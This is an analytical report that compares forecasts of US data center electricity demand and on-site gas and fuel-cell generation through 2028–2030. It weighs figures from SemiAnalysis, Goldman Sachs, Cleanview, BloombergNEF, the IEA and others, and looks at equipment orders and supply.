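The investment bank Goldman Sachs publishes yearly US figures that can be compared directly with SemiAnalysis's. Its *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026) reports 8.5 GW of capacity added in 2025 and forecasts 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027. The bank's commodities analysts use schedules from the data firm Aterio, which tracks each site's permits, announcements and satellite images. In November they wrote that another 52 GW could open in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

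| US data center capacity added | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 8.5 GW | 13.6 GW | 36.3 GW | 52 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | – | 21 GW | 33.8 GW (top 20 states only) | 62.2 GW |

Goldman also warns that many projects will be late. In the past, about 72% of the data centers due within a year opened on time. Goldman now expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to open on time, and about 50% of the capacity due in the next two years.

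It is tempting to cut the 36.3 GW in half, but that would probably count the delays twice. Goldman describes its yearly figures as "scheduled". Yet after adjusting for delays, it still expects 11.5 GW in the last three quarters of 2026, on top of 2.2 GW in the first:

2.2 GW + 11.5 GW = 13.7 GW

That is almost exactly the year's "scheduled" amount. Reaching Goldman's forecast of 95 GW of total capacity by the end of 2027 also requires both the 13.6 GW and the 36.3 GW in full. Both figures therefore seem to include the discount already.

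Growth in 2026 has so far been about what Goldman expected. In late November, Goldman reported that US capacity had grown by nearly 30% since January. From a base of about 45 GW, that is an increase of roughly 13 GW.

Goldman assumes that data centers draw only 70% of their capacity, which helps explain how the grid has met demand in 2026. If data centers generate their own power for 3 GW of the 13.6 GW, the other 10.6 GW draws about 7.4 GW from the grid. That is less than 10 GW, which BNEF considers the most the grid has ever connected in a year.

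The same assumption reduces the need for on-site power in 2028. Suppose data centers get all 15 GW of the accredited capacity that SemiAnalysis expects new plants to add:

52 GW × 0.70 = 36.4 GW drawn

36.4 GW − 15 GW = 21.4 GW left for on-site power

21.4 GW ÷ 36.4 GW ≈ 59%

The same calculation for 2027 gives an on-site share of 41%. Including the 3 GW from 2026, about 48 GW of data centers would run on on-site power by the end of 2028. Goldman's demand forecast therefore supports SemiAnalysis's conclusion, as long as the 52 GW already allows for delays. If it doesn't, and half of that capacity is delayed, the on-site share in 2028 drops to 18% and the cumulative total to about 22 GW. The 70% figure may also overstate what the grid can supply, because a utility that promises firm service has to plan for the most the customer may draw.

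Goldman's regional outlook gives less support to SemiAnalysis's forecast. In May, Goldman expected new power plants to meet most of the added demand in Texas, where SemiAnalysis places 18 GW of the data centers due in 2028. By September it was more cautious and expected the Texas grid, ERCOT, to come under strain around 2028, according to the journalist 赵 in *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"，涡轮机、变压器与政治阻力成最大瓶颈*.

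451 Research, a unit of S&P Global, forecasts higher demand. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives the unit's April outlook, in which data centers' demand for grid power rises from 64.4 GW in 2025 to 183.2 GW in 2030. Ten months earlier, 451 Research had expected 117.1 GW for 2030. The new figures imply that grid demand will grow by an average of about 24 GW a year, well above the 15 to 20 GW of accredited capacity that SemiAnalysis expects new plants to add.

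451 Research is forecasting how much power data centers will want from utilities, which may be more than utilities can deliver, so its forecast doesn't imply confidence in the grid. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* notes doubts about whether the grid can absorb even an earlier, lower forecast. Chris Taylor, whose company GridStor builds batteries for data centers, told S&P Global he would "take the under" on the 2030 figure, though he still expected a huge market.

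Forecasters disagree on how much capacity already exists. Goldman's figures imply about 45 GW at the end of 2025, and 451 Research's 64.4 GW includes cryptocurrency mines. The *2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026) from Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for on-site power, uses estimates from the consultancy McKinsey of about 80 GW in 2025 and 150 GW in 2028. McKinsey's estimates imply 70 GW of growth in three years, compared with 102 GW in Goldman's figures. If developers added about 23 GW each year, 15 GW of new grid supply a year would cover nearly two-thirds of the growth, and SemiAnalysis's "well over half" would be wrong.

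Recent revisions have mostly been upward. In September, Goldman raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2030 from 83 GW to 108 GW. These increases only weakly support SemiAnalysis's forecast. Forecasters watch the same construction sites and spending plans, so they can all be too optimistic at once.

Brad Gerstner made the most pessimistic of these estimates, guessing about 25 GW for 2027 when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW worldwide. Goldman's forecast for the US alone is higher than Gerstner's. Ontiveros and colleagues replied to Gerstner by citing 40 campuses that total over 24 GW. Most of them were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside, and hundreds of other sites were also well advanced. For Gerstner to be right, nearly everything outside those 40 campuses would have to slip into 2028.

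Satellite images can't show whether a finished building has power, so Gerstner could still be right if electricity arrives late. A shortfall on his scale would make the on-site forecast much less likely to come true. Cutting SemiAnalysis's US figure for 2027 in the same proportion gives about 20 GW. The grid could serve 15 GW of that, leaving about 5 GW for on-site power.

### Late projects and phantom requests

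In April 2026 Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of US data centers due to open that year was under construction. Other news outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers had been canceled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues objected to both numbers. Their satellite analysis found that two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also argued that Sightline mostly tracked large, publicly announced projects, many of which were never likely to open in 2026. For example, the developer of Data City, a 5 GW campus, promised 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. Some trackers also listed all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst's campus in San Marcos, Texas, for 2026, although Cloudburst had promised only 50 MW that year.

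Later evidence favors SemiAnalysis on this point. Goldman's November figures imply that about 13 GW had opened in less than 11 months, more than Sightline thought was due in the whole year. Goldman puts the usual construction time at 18 to 24 months, so almost all of those sites must have been under construction in April. Sightline apparently missed many of them.

Connection queues can create a similar false impression of cancellations. They can include phantom requests, which are applications to connect a data center that nobody will build at that site. If a developer wants one 500 MW campus and applies to four utilities, their queues grow by a total of 2,000 MW. When the developer picks a site and withdraws the other three requests, 1,500 MW seems to have been canceled, even though the campus is still going ahead.

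Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 311 GW of the more than 410 GW in ERCOT's queue in April was phantom demand. Even the remaining 100 GW or so exceeds ERCOT's record peak demand. They write that requests from large loads nationwide rose from 500 GW in December 2025 to over 1,000 GW six months later.

Utilities can remove phantom requests by making applicants risk money. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that Ohio Power's pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW because of a new tariff. BloombergNEF found much less evidence that requiring projects to be at an advanced stage speeds up connections. Texas now requires applicants to prove they control their land and pay a study fee of at least $100,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings have slowed, but the fee is tiny compared with the cost of a large campus.

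Phantom requests are a strong objection to forecasts based on queues, but a weak one to SemiAnalysis's, which starts from individual sites. They may affect the 40 GW mainly by slowing grid connections. Utilities that clear out weak applications can study serious ones sooner, and some of those developers might then not need their own plants. The queue for power plants is also inflated, because developers will never build much of what is in it. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites Goldman's count of about 2,600 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect, more than twice the capacity already on the grid.

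### SemiAnalysis's record

Nearly all the evidence about SemiAnalysis's past forecasts comes from SemiAnalysis. One of its better-documented successes was spotting a delay by the developer Core Scientific, which had promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW across several sites by the end of 2025. Images showed that several buildings at the site in Denton, Texas, still had no cooling equipment in late October. SemiAnalysis says it warned clients of the delay before CoreWeave reported its quarterly results. It also says it was the first to spot a pause in Microsoft's data center leasing in December 2024.

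SemiAnalysis's account of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius shows how close tracking can reveal delays. The developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months and 100 MW by the end of 2025. Satellite images from mid-December showed that cooling equipment for the second 25 MW was still being installed. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

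These are successes SemiAnalysis chose to publicize, and it has not published a matching list of misses. The small revisions to its 2026 forecasts show that the forecasts were stable, not that they were accurate. SemiAnalysis forecast 21 GW of US additions in 2026, but by Goldman's count developers had added only about 13 GW by late November. Some of the gap may come from differences in counting, since SemiAnalysis might record a building as complete before Aterio records it as active. If those differences don't explain the gap, the forecast was well over a third too high.

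It is also easier to tell that a half-finished building will be late than to forecast on-site power two years ahead, when developers haven't started building many of the sites. SemiAnalysis's forecast that about 3 GW of computing will run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026 will soon provide a more relevant test.

### How much will run on on-site power

Goldman's estimates of on-site power have risen along with its demand forecasts. In Goldman Sachs' *Fuel Cells Could Help Meet the Power Demand from Data Centers* (2025), published that November, the bank expected behind-the-meter plants to supply a quarter to a third of the growth in data centers' electricity use from 2024 to 2030. It put that growth at 730 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, apparently for the whole world, and the new on-site capacity at up to 25 GW. Running without a break, 25 GW would produce:

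25 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 219 TWh a year

That is 30% of 730 TWh, so the estimate allows for almost no spare generators. Developers would have to install considerably more nameplate capacity.

In September 2026 Goldman raised its forecast for worldwide behind-the-meter capacity in 2030 from 40 GW to 67 GW, according to the journalist 张 in *电网排队太久，AI数据中心转向“自发电” ，燃料电池站上C位*. The earlier figure happens to match SemiAnalysis's 40 GW, but it covers the whole world in 2030 rather than the US in 2028. Goldman now expects on-site gas plants and fuel cells to supply about 25% of data centers' electricity worldwide in 2030, and 28% in the US.

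The US share seems to combine two estimates. 赵 reports that Goldman expects about 30 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, which would deliver just over 20 GW, or 20% of data center demand. The 12 GW of fuel cells that Goldman forecasts for the US would supply roughly the other 8%. Goldman sees on-site gas as a temporary solution and expects large customers to prefer the grid in the long run because the grid is cheaper and more reliable.

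Bloom Energy's *2026 Data Center Power Report Mid-Year Pulse* (2026) gives the results of an April survey of 156 decision-makers at hyperscalers, other data center companies and chip developers, 79% of them in the US. Respondents expected that in 2030 about a third of all US data center sites would run entirely on on-site power, defined as "a fully islanded microgrid delivering 100% of data center power".

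Taken literally, the one-third figure is very hard to believe. Almost all existing data centers use the grid. If they stay connected, developers would have to build one islanded site for every two existing ones, and no new grid-connected sites, for islanded sites to reach a third of the total. In July, Axios counted only 59 data centers with plans for their own power. The respondents were probably thinking of new sites or very large ones.

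The surveys don't show a clear trend either. APMdigest's *Onsite Generation Expected to Fully Power 27% of Data Center Facilities* takes its 27% figure from Bloom Energy's 2025 report. The share rose to about a third in November 2025, when 92 people at hyperscalers and companies that lease out data center space answered the question, and was still about a third the following April. But the April group also included chip developers, so the results aren't directly comparable. Bloom later wrote on its website that a third of these companies expected to operate data centers powered entirely onsite. That differs from a third of facilities, because a company with only one such site would count.

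Bloom sells the equipment that its survey suggests is popular. The survey was double-blind, meaning neither Bloom nor the respondents knew who the other was, which reduces the pressure to please the sponsor. But Bloom paid for the survey and decided which results to emphasize.

The more useful result is that 61% of developers say on-site power would be their main strategy if the grid held up a project, while only 12% would move to a site with power. This supports SemiAnalysis's argument that a grid shortfall will lead developers to build on-site plants. Bloom's November survey also suggests that more developers may face grid delays than expect to, because utilities predicted waits 1.5 to 2 years longer than their customers did.

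Other survey answers fit SemiAnalysis's forecast less well. Respondents expected to open 13% of their planned capacity in 2026 and 22% in 2028, an increase of about 70%, while SemiAnalysis expects US additions to triple over the same period. Companies may not have planned all their 2028 projects yet, which could explain some of the difference.

| Source | Date | Estimate | Unit | Out of what | Target year |
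|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | 40 GW or more | IT capacity or generators, unclear | US total | 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | Well over half | Sites or GW, unclear | New US data centers | Each year from 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2025 | A quarter to a third | Electricity | Growth in data center use, apparently worldwide | 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, via 张 | September 2026 | 67 GW | Generating capacity | World total | 2030 |
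| Goldman Sachs, via 张 | September 2026 | 25% | Electricity | All data centers worldwide | 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, via 张 | September 2026 | 28% | Electricity | All US data centers | 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | November 2025 | About a third | Sites with only on-site power | All US sites | 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | April 2026 | About a third | Sites with only on-site power | All US sites | 2030 |

Goldman's 28% and SemiAnalysis's "well over half" could both be right, because the first is a share of all data centers and the second is a share of new ones. Goldman expects US data centers to draw 31 GW in 2025, 66 GW in 2027 and 108 GW in 2030, with on-site plants supplying 28% of the 2030 total, or about 30 GW. If 25 GW of that served growth after 2027 and 5 GW served earlier growth, on-site plants would supply 60% of the 42 GW added after 2027.

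SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to grow sooner than Goldman does. Goldman's US forecast comes to about 42 GW of generators in 2030, enough for some 26 GW of IT capacity at Shackelford's overbuild ratio. If SemiAnalysis's 40 GW means IT capacity, it would require about 66 GW of generators by 2028. If it means generator capacity, the two firms forecast about the same amount, but SemiAnalysis expects it two years earlier.

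Goldman forecasts less on-site power than SemiAnalysis because it expects less demand by 2030, not because it expects the grid to add more. In its forecast, on-site plants supply 30 GW in 2030, which leaves 78 GW for the grid, 47 GW more than in 2025. That increase averages about 9 GW a year, less than the 15 GW of new accredited capacity in SemiAnalysis's forecast.

That demand figure may already be out of date. Goldman's commodities analysts think 52 GW of capacity could open in 2028. If it ran at 70% of capacity, it would raise demand from 66 GW to about 102 GW, nearly the level the September forecast gives for 2030. If the analysts are right, either demand almost stops growing after 2028 or the September demand forecast and Goldman's on-site forecast are both too low.

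Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Disruptive Technology* cites a power shortfall of 45 GW for US data centers by 2028. That is close to SemiAnalysis's 40 GW of behind-the-meter power, but developers may not fill the whole shortfall with their own plants. In May, Goldman's commodities analysts warned that the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest might have to turn some data centers away.

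## Counts of planned and operating projects

Most of the on-site power plants that will run data centers in 2028 should already have left evidence, such as an air permit, a securities filing or cleared land. Several organizations track this evidence. During 2026, their counts of planned US generators ranged from 56 GW to 189 GW, but none found more than about 5 GW operating.

### How the trackers work

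Cleanview began with hundreds of permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases. Air permits are especially useful because they often list the model and output of each turbine, which a press release can leave out. Cleanview then checked satellite images to see whether work on each power plant had started.

Images are useful for catching exaggerated claims about construction. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador campus in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the site had shown no noticeable activity for months. Images are less useful for predicting whether a plant will be late. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, so a site with finished buildings and no generators could still open on schedule. Images also help only if a tracker knows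 which sites to check. Thomas describes an engine plant in West Jordan, Utah, that started running with almost no press coverage, although it is one of the largest of its kind in the country.

Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants worldwide, reviews regulatory filings, air permits and company announcements and cross-checks them against industry data, according to IBTimes UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. BloombergNEF uses permits, news reports and company announcements. The IEA took Global Energy Monitor's list and examined the sites by satellite, so its count is not independent of Global Energy Monitor's.

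### Cleanview's count in mid-2026

By June 2026 Cleanview had found 59 data centers whose developers planned to generate their own power.

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Generating capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |
| Total | 59 | 88.9 GW | |

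These figures are for generator capacity. Cleanview's summary also uses the rounded total of 90 GW to describe the data centers themselves, which is probably why news reports disagree about what it measures.

Developers announced 92% of the capacity after the start of 2025, and few of those projects have had time to open or fail, so the 2.2% is not a success rate. Newly announced projects are getting bigger. The 39 announced in 2025 average about 1.5 GW, and the 11 announced in the first five months of 2026 average about 2.4 GW, which is more than the four operating plants combined. xAI owns three quarters of the operating capacity.

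Cleanview's outlook for 2027 lists about 7.8 GW of projects as under construction, about seven times the 1.1 GW in the table. The outlook counts a project once work on the data center has begun, even if work on the power plant has not. Two campuses for OpenAI and Oracle account for about 5 GW of the total. The one in Shackelford County, Texas, had five buildings going up but no visible generating equipment. The one in New Mexico had no buildings going up as of April. The 7.8 GW figure is a reasonable guide to which developers are serious, but the 1.1 GW figure better measures how much generating capacity was physically under construction in June.

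Cleanview estimates that its 90 GW equals more than 25% of all planned data center capacity in the country. In February, when its count was 56 GW at 46 data centers, it put the share at roughly 30%. Both shares are far below the "well over half" that SemiAnalysis expects from 2028, and they are probably overstated because they compare generator capacity with data center capacity. However, they cover projects planned for any year, including grid-connected ones that may wait into the 2030s or never open. Sites with their own power could therefore make up most of what opens in 2028 even if they are a minority of all planned capacity.

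### Why the totals differ

BloombergNEF's counts appear in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), the emissions analysis by Day and Chediak, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Martos (2026) gives Global Energy Monitor's latest count in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. Cleanview's later totals appear in an AFP story, Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*, and a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

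| 2026 | Tracker | Area | Planned generators | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview | US | 56 GW | – | – |
| March | BloombergNEF | World | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| June | Cleanview | US | 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| August | Cleanview | US | 97 GW | – | – |
| August | BloombergNEF | US | 126 GW | – | – |
| August | Global Energy Monitor | US | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not included |
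| October | Cleanview | US | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| November | BloombergNEF | US | 165 GW | – | – |
| November | BloombergNEF | World | 181 GW | – | – |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from their dates. Cleanview's total doubled between February and October, and BloombergNEF's US total rose by 39 GW between August and November. Global Energy Monitor recorded just over 4 GW of gas plants for data centers in early 2024 and more than 97 GW in 2025.

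Region matters much less, since the US accounts for more than 90% of BloombergNEF's November total.

In August, Global Energy Monitor's US total was almost twice Cleanview's count from about the same time. Martos includes any gas plant whose main customers are data centers, "behind-the-meter or dedicated". A dedicated plant might be located away from the data center and deliver its power over public lines, in which case it would not count toward SemiAnalysis's 40 GW.

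The equipment also suggests that the two lists contain different kinds of plant. Engines and simple gas turbines make up just under half of the capacity that Martos ties to data centers, and much of the rest is probably combined-cycle. Cleanview found only one project with plans for the heavy-duty turbines that large combined-cycle plants normally use.

The same organization can publish different totals depending on whether it counts early proposals. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's main report on the subject, cite 5.6 GW under construction, more than 70 GW in development and 21 GW proposed. The sum, about 97 GW, matches Global Energy Monitor's 2025 figure. Elsewhere they refer to a pipeline of "more than 75 GW", which apparently excludes the 21 GW of proposals. A slide by their colleague Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, shows only 47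 GW for the US and does not define its categories.

Cleanview has also changed what it counts. In June it counted 59 data centers, and in October it introduced a tracker of more than 100 gas plants. A data center can have more than one plant, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that 40 new data centers appeared in four months.

BloombergNEF treats its total as a sign of potential scale and does not predict that developers will build it all. In mid-2026 it had found target opening dates for only about 69 GW (56%) of the 124 GW it was then tracking. Martos reports that nearly a quarter of the projects tied to data centers have no start year and more than half have no named equipment manufacturer. A plant without a date or a manufacturer is weak evidence for a forecast about 2028.

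### How much developers have started

The IEA's satellite survey is useful because it follows the same sites over time. Spencer and Singh report on 63 power plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No visible work | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | About 5% |

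Over the year, developers broke ground on roughly 7 GW and completed almost no capacity. Clearing land costs little compared with buying generators, so visible structures are a firmer sign of progress than cleared land. About 5.5 GW, or 11% of the capacity, has visible structures, which is close to the 5.6 GW that the IEA lists as under construction.

Construction seems to have accelerated after February. Martos's 16.9 GW for mid-2026 is three times the IEA's figure, and Cleanview's 15.8 GW for October is close to Martos's. But the steep rise in Cleanview's figures from 1.1 GW in June is doubtful, because Thomas wrote in October that capacity under construction had "roughly quadrupled" since the June report, which would bring it to only 4.4 GW. He also wrote that operating capacity had nearly doubled, which gives just under 4 GW instead of 4.9 GW.

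The most likely explanation is that Cleanview revised its June figures when it began recording the status of each generating unit separately. The new tracker may also include plants that the June report missed. So a large part of the apparent growth between June and October could come from better counting.

The IEA has published the lowest forecast based on these counts. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generators worldwide by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of data center demand. In the US they expect on-site projects to cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in data center capacity up to 2030. Their reasons for caution include the shortage of turbines, the need for spare generators and most developers' preference for the grid.

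The IEA's range for the world now looks low. If developers finish everything that Cleanview listed as under construction in October, the US alone will have about 21 GW, the middle of that range. They would probably finish well before 2030.

BloombergNEF also expects most data centers to have grid connections, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Many of those sites could still have their own plants. The same article counts one off-grid data center in operation, xAI's Colossus 2. Cleanview had counted four behind-the-meter plants by June, but that category is broader because it includes plants at sites with grid connections.

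### The growth needed in 2028

In June, Cleanview expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW of generators to be operating by the end of 2026. At Shackelford's overbuild ratio, that would power only about 1.8 GW of computing. Cleanview's October count was 4.9 GW, already above that forecast.

Cleanview projected a total of 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The total would reach 13 GW if developers finished on time at every site where they had started building or signed a tenant. It would reach only 5 GW if many projects ran into delays like those that had already hit sites in New Mexico and New Jersey.

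If SemiAnalysis's 40 GW is a running total and also refers to generators, the amount that developers would have to bring online in 2028 is:

40 GW − 13 GW = 27 GW

40 GW − 5 GW = 35 GW

Even the smaller of these is nearly three times the 10 GW that Cleanview thought possible in 2027 if everything went well. If the 40 GW refers to IT capacity, it needs about 66 GW of generators, and the task becomes much harder:

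66 GW − 13 GW = 53 GW

66 GW − 5 GW = 61 GW

Martos counts 52 GW of gas plants under construction in the US for all purposes. Developers would have to start up more than that in a single year for data centers alone.

Cleanview's projections are out of date, because its October 2026 count had already almost reached its low projection for the end of 2027. The last row of the next table therefore assumes that every plant under construction in October 2026 will be running by the end of 2027.

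| Generators running at the end of 2027 | Needed in 2028 if 40 GW means generators | Needed in 2028 if 40 GW means IT capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW (Cleanview, low) | 35 GW | 61 GW |
| 13 GW (Cleanview, high) | 27 GW | 53 GW |
| 21 GW (October count, all finished) | 19 GW | 45 GW |

Adding 19 gigawatts in a year looks possible, though that would be about four times all the capacity running in October 2026. Adding 45 is very hard to believe given these counts. Fuel cells and engines at sites that no tracker has found would reduce the gap, but tens of gigawatts of power plants are hard to miss.

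In June 2026, plants that were operating, under construction or permitted had 35.6 GW of generators. If developers finished all of them by the end of 2028, they would fall slightly short of 40 GW of generators and support only about 22 GW of computing. If the forecast means 40 GW of computing, developers would need another 30 GW of generators that had no permit in June. Some developers can still get permits in time, particularly in states such as Ohio, where a 2025 law created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants.

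SemiAnalysis's and Cleanview's outlooks start to diverge before 2028. If growth is constant, as in the earlier illustration of SemiAnalysis's method, the grid falls about 15 GW short of new data center demand in 2027. Covering that shortfall with on-site power would take about 25 GW of generators, two and a half times Cleanview's best case for the year. If on-site generation in 2027 falls well below 25 GW, that would be an early sign that the 2028 forecast is too high.

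Recent growth is the best evidence for the forecast. Operating capacity would have to double about every seven months to get from 4.9 GW in October 2026 to 66 GW at the end of 2028. Thomas reported that capacity had nearly doubled in the four months to October. But when the total is this small, a few campuses can double it. Each later doubling would take many more crews, pipelines and generators than the one before.

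### How many proposals become power plants

Thomas says in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* that around 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. He expects 20% to 25% of the current pipeline to do so, because many of the plants depend on uncertain data centers. His estimate covers all 378 GW of gas plants in development in the US, half of which would directly power data centers.

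The table compares those rates with the share of each tracker's total that would have to be running by the end of 2028.

| Tracker's US total | Share needed for 40 GW of generators | Share needed for 66 GW of generators |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, 115 GW | 35% | 57% |
| BloombergNEF, 165 GW | 24% | 40% |
| Global Energy Monitor, 189 GW | 21% | 35% |

At the historical completion rate of 30%, none of the three totals would reach 66 GW. Two would reach 40 GW, but one of those, Global Energy Monitor's, may include plants that are not behind the meter. The historical rate also has no deadline, so a plant that opens in 2033 would count as a success in Thomas's figures even though it would supply no power by 2028.

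On-site plants will probably do better than past gas projects. Developers who built plants to sell power to the grid had to wait for a connection and hope that electricity prices would justify the cost. An on-site plant can run without a grid connection, and its customer may lose far more from a delay than the plant costs. Developers can also install engines and small turbines in stages, so a project that never reaches its full size may still deliver several hundred megawatts.

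Other differences have the opposite effect. Thomas, quoted by the American Public Power Association, says phantom projects, the counterpart of phantom requests in connection queues, made him skeptical of many announcements. If a developer proposes the same 1 GW plant at four sites, the completion rate can be at most 25%. A plant with one intended customer also fails if that customer leaves, whereas a grid-connected plant can sell to someone else. Fermi's Texas campus stalled because it lacked a tenant rather than a grid connection.

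It is also unclear whether the 30% is a share of projects or of gigawatts. If developers finish small plants more often than large ones, the share of capacity that gets built will be lower than the share of projects. The difference matters more now that the average proposal is over 2 GW.

Developers could still announce plants after 2026 and open them by the end of 2028, and a completion rate applied to today's lists would miss those plants. However, politics may reduce the number that get built. After the November elections, Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, predicted pauses in some of the largest markets and fewer on-site gas plants in some states. The earlier gas projects behind the 30% figure didn't face political obstacles on that scale, so even his summer estimate of 20% to 25% may prove too high.

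## Manufacturers' orders and factory capacity

Manufacturers' order books should be a better guide than lists of planned projects to how much behind-the-meter power US data centers will have by 2028. A developer can announce a power plant at almost no cost, but has to pay a deposit to order the generators and often wait years for delivery.

### The machines developers are buying

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a generator. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to generate power on land, and it reaches full power within 10 minutes. An industrial turbine is designed for use on land. It runs cooler and costs less to maintain, but burns more fuel for the same power and takes about 20 minutes to start.

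Large combined-cycle plants use turbines of around 400 MW and recover the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which makes them 50% to 80% more efficient than a gas turbine alone. But the core of a large turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and has to travel by special barge, rail car or trailer. A data center that relies on one or two such machines loses a large share of its power when one stops. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an off-grid site might need a whole second plant as a spare.

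Reciprocating engines work like car engines, with pistons turning a shaft. High-speed engines are small and arrive in containers or on trucks, while medium-speed ones can be more than 45 feet long. Heat, dust and running below full power affect engines less than turbines. Their drawback is that a large site has many of them to maintain. If each of Shackelford's roughly 540 engines ran all year and needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, mechanics would do about 45 services a week.

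Solid-oxide fuel cells generate electricity from gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen taken from the gas, which releases electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, combines stacks of about 1 kW into 65 kW modules, and those modules into 325 kW units. Fuel cells emit little air pollution besides carbon dioxide, so air permits are easier to get. The stacks wear out after five or six years.

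| Machine | Unit size | Price per kW, installed | Efficiency | Wait for delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 33–40% | 12–36 months | Weeks for small units |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 33–40% | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Large combined-cycle | About 400 MW per gas turbine | $2,400–2,600 | Over 60% | Into 2028 and 2029 | 24–30 months |
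| High-speed engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | 15–24 months | Weeks |
| Medium-speed engine | 5–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% | – | Weeks |

Most of the prices and wait times come from Pandey and colleagues' December 2025 survey. The combined-cycle price is Lazard's 2026 figure for plants opening after 2028. The efficiencies of the smaller turbines are calculated from the combined-cycle figure, and the efficiencies of engines and fuel cells are calculated from the gas they use per kilowatt-hour.

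The December prices are now too low, at least for turbines. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, one of the three biggest turbine makers, expects the equipment in its 2026 orders, excluding the rest of the plant, to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than in its 2025 orders. Boom Supersonic, a jet company that has started selling turbines, was charging about $1,000 per kilowatt for hardware alone in 2025. If hardware made up $1,000 per kilowatt of the cost of a typical aeroderivative plant, a 50% rise in its price would bring the total to between $2,200 and $2,500 per kilowatt.

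Actual projects cost at least that much. Chevron's plant for Microsoft works out to more than $2,600 per kilowatt. SemiAnalysis estimates $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, or about $3,050 per kilowatt of generators at Shackelford's overbuild ratio, though its estimate may include batteries and other equipment.

Waits for turbines have also grown. Holbrook and colleagues write that turbines are sold out until after 2030 because data center developers are competing with utilities for them. Developers have turned to engines because utilities have much less use for them. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals with Enchanted Rock for 300 to 500 MW. The company's engines produce 0.5 MW apiece, so each deal requires 600 to 1,000 of them.

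Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, expects this to reverse. According to Utility Dive, he told investors in October 2025 that heavy-duty turbines would win in the 2030s because mobile generators and fuel cells cost more per megawatt and more to fuel. His company sells heavy-duty turbines, but the cost figures support his claim for combined-cycle plants that run all year. His prediction makes little difference for 2028, because a developer who orders a large turbine today will probably not receive it until after 2030.

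### The 75 GW of firm orders

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for behind-the-meter AI computing, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter. Holbrook and colleagues say the count includes only binding orders that manufacturers have received, matched to individual projects, and not announcements. They also found 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier.

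At Shackelford's overbuild ratio, the orders would support:

75 GW ÷ 1.64 ≈ 46 GW of IT capacity

That is more than the 40 GW forecast under either meaning of a gigawatt, but only if all the ordered equipment goes to US sites and is in working plants by the end of 2028.

The assumption that the orders are all for the US is probably the safest. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis specified that the 12 manufacturers it counted had won their orders "in the US alone". The September count has no such label, but the US has over 90% of the on-site gas capacity in BloombergNEF's world total and likely has a similar share of the orders.

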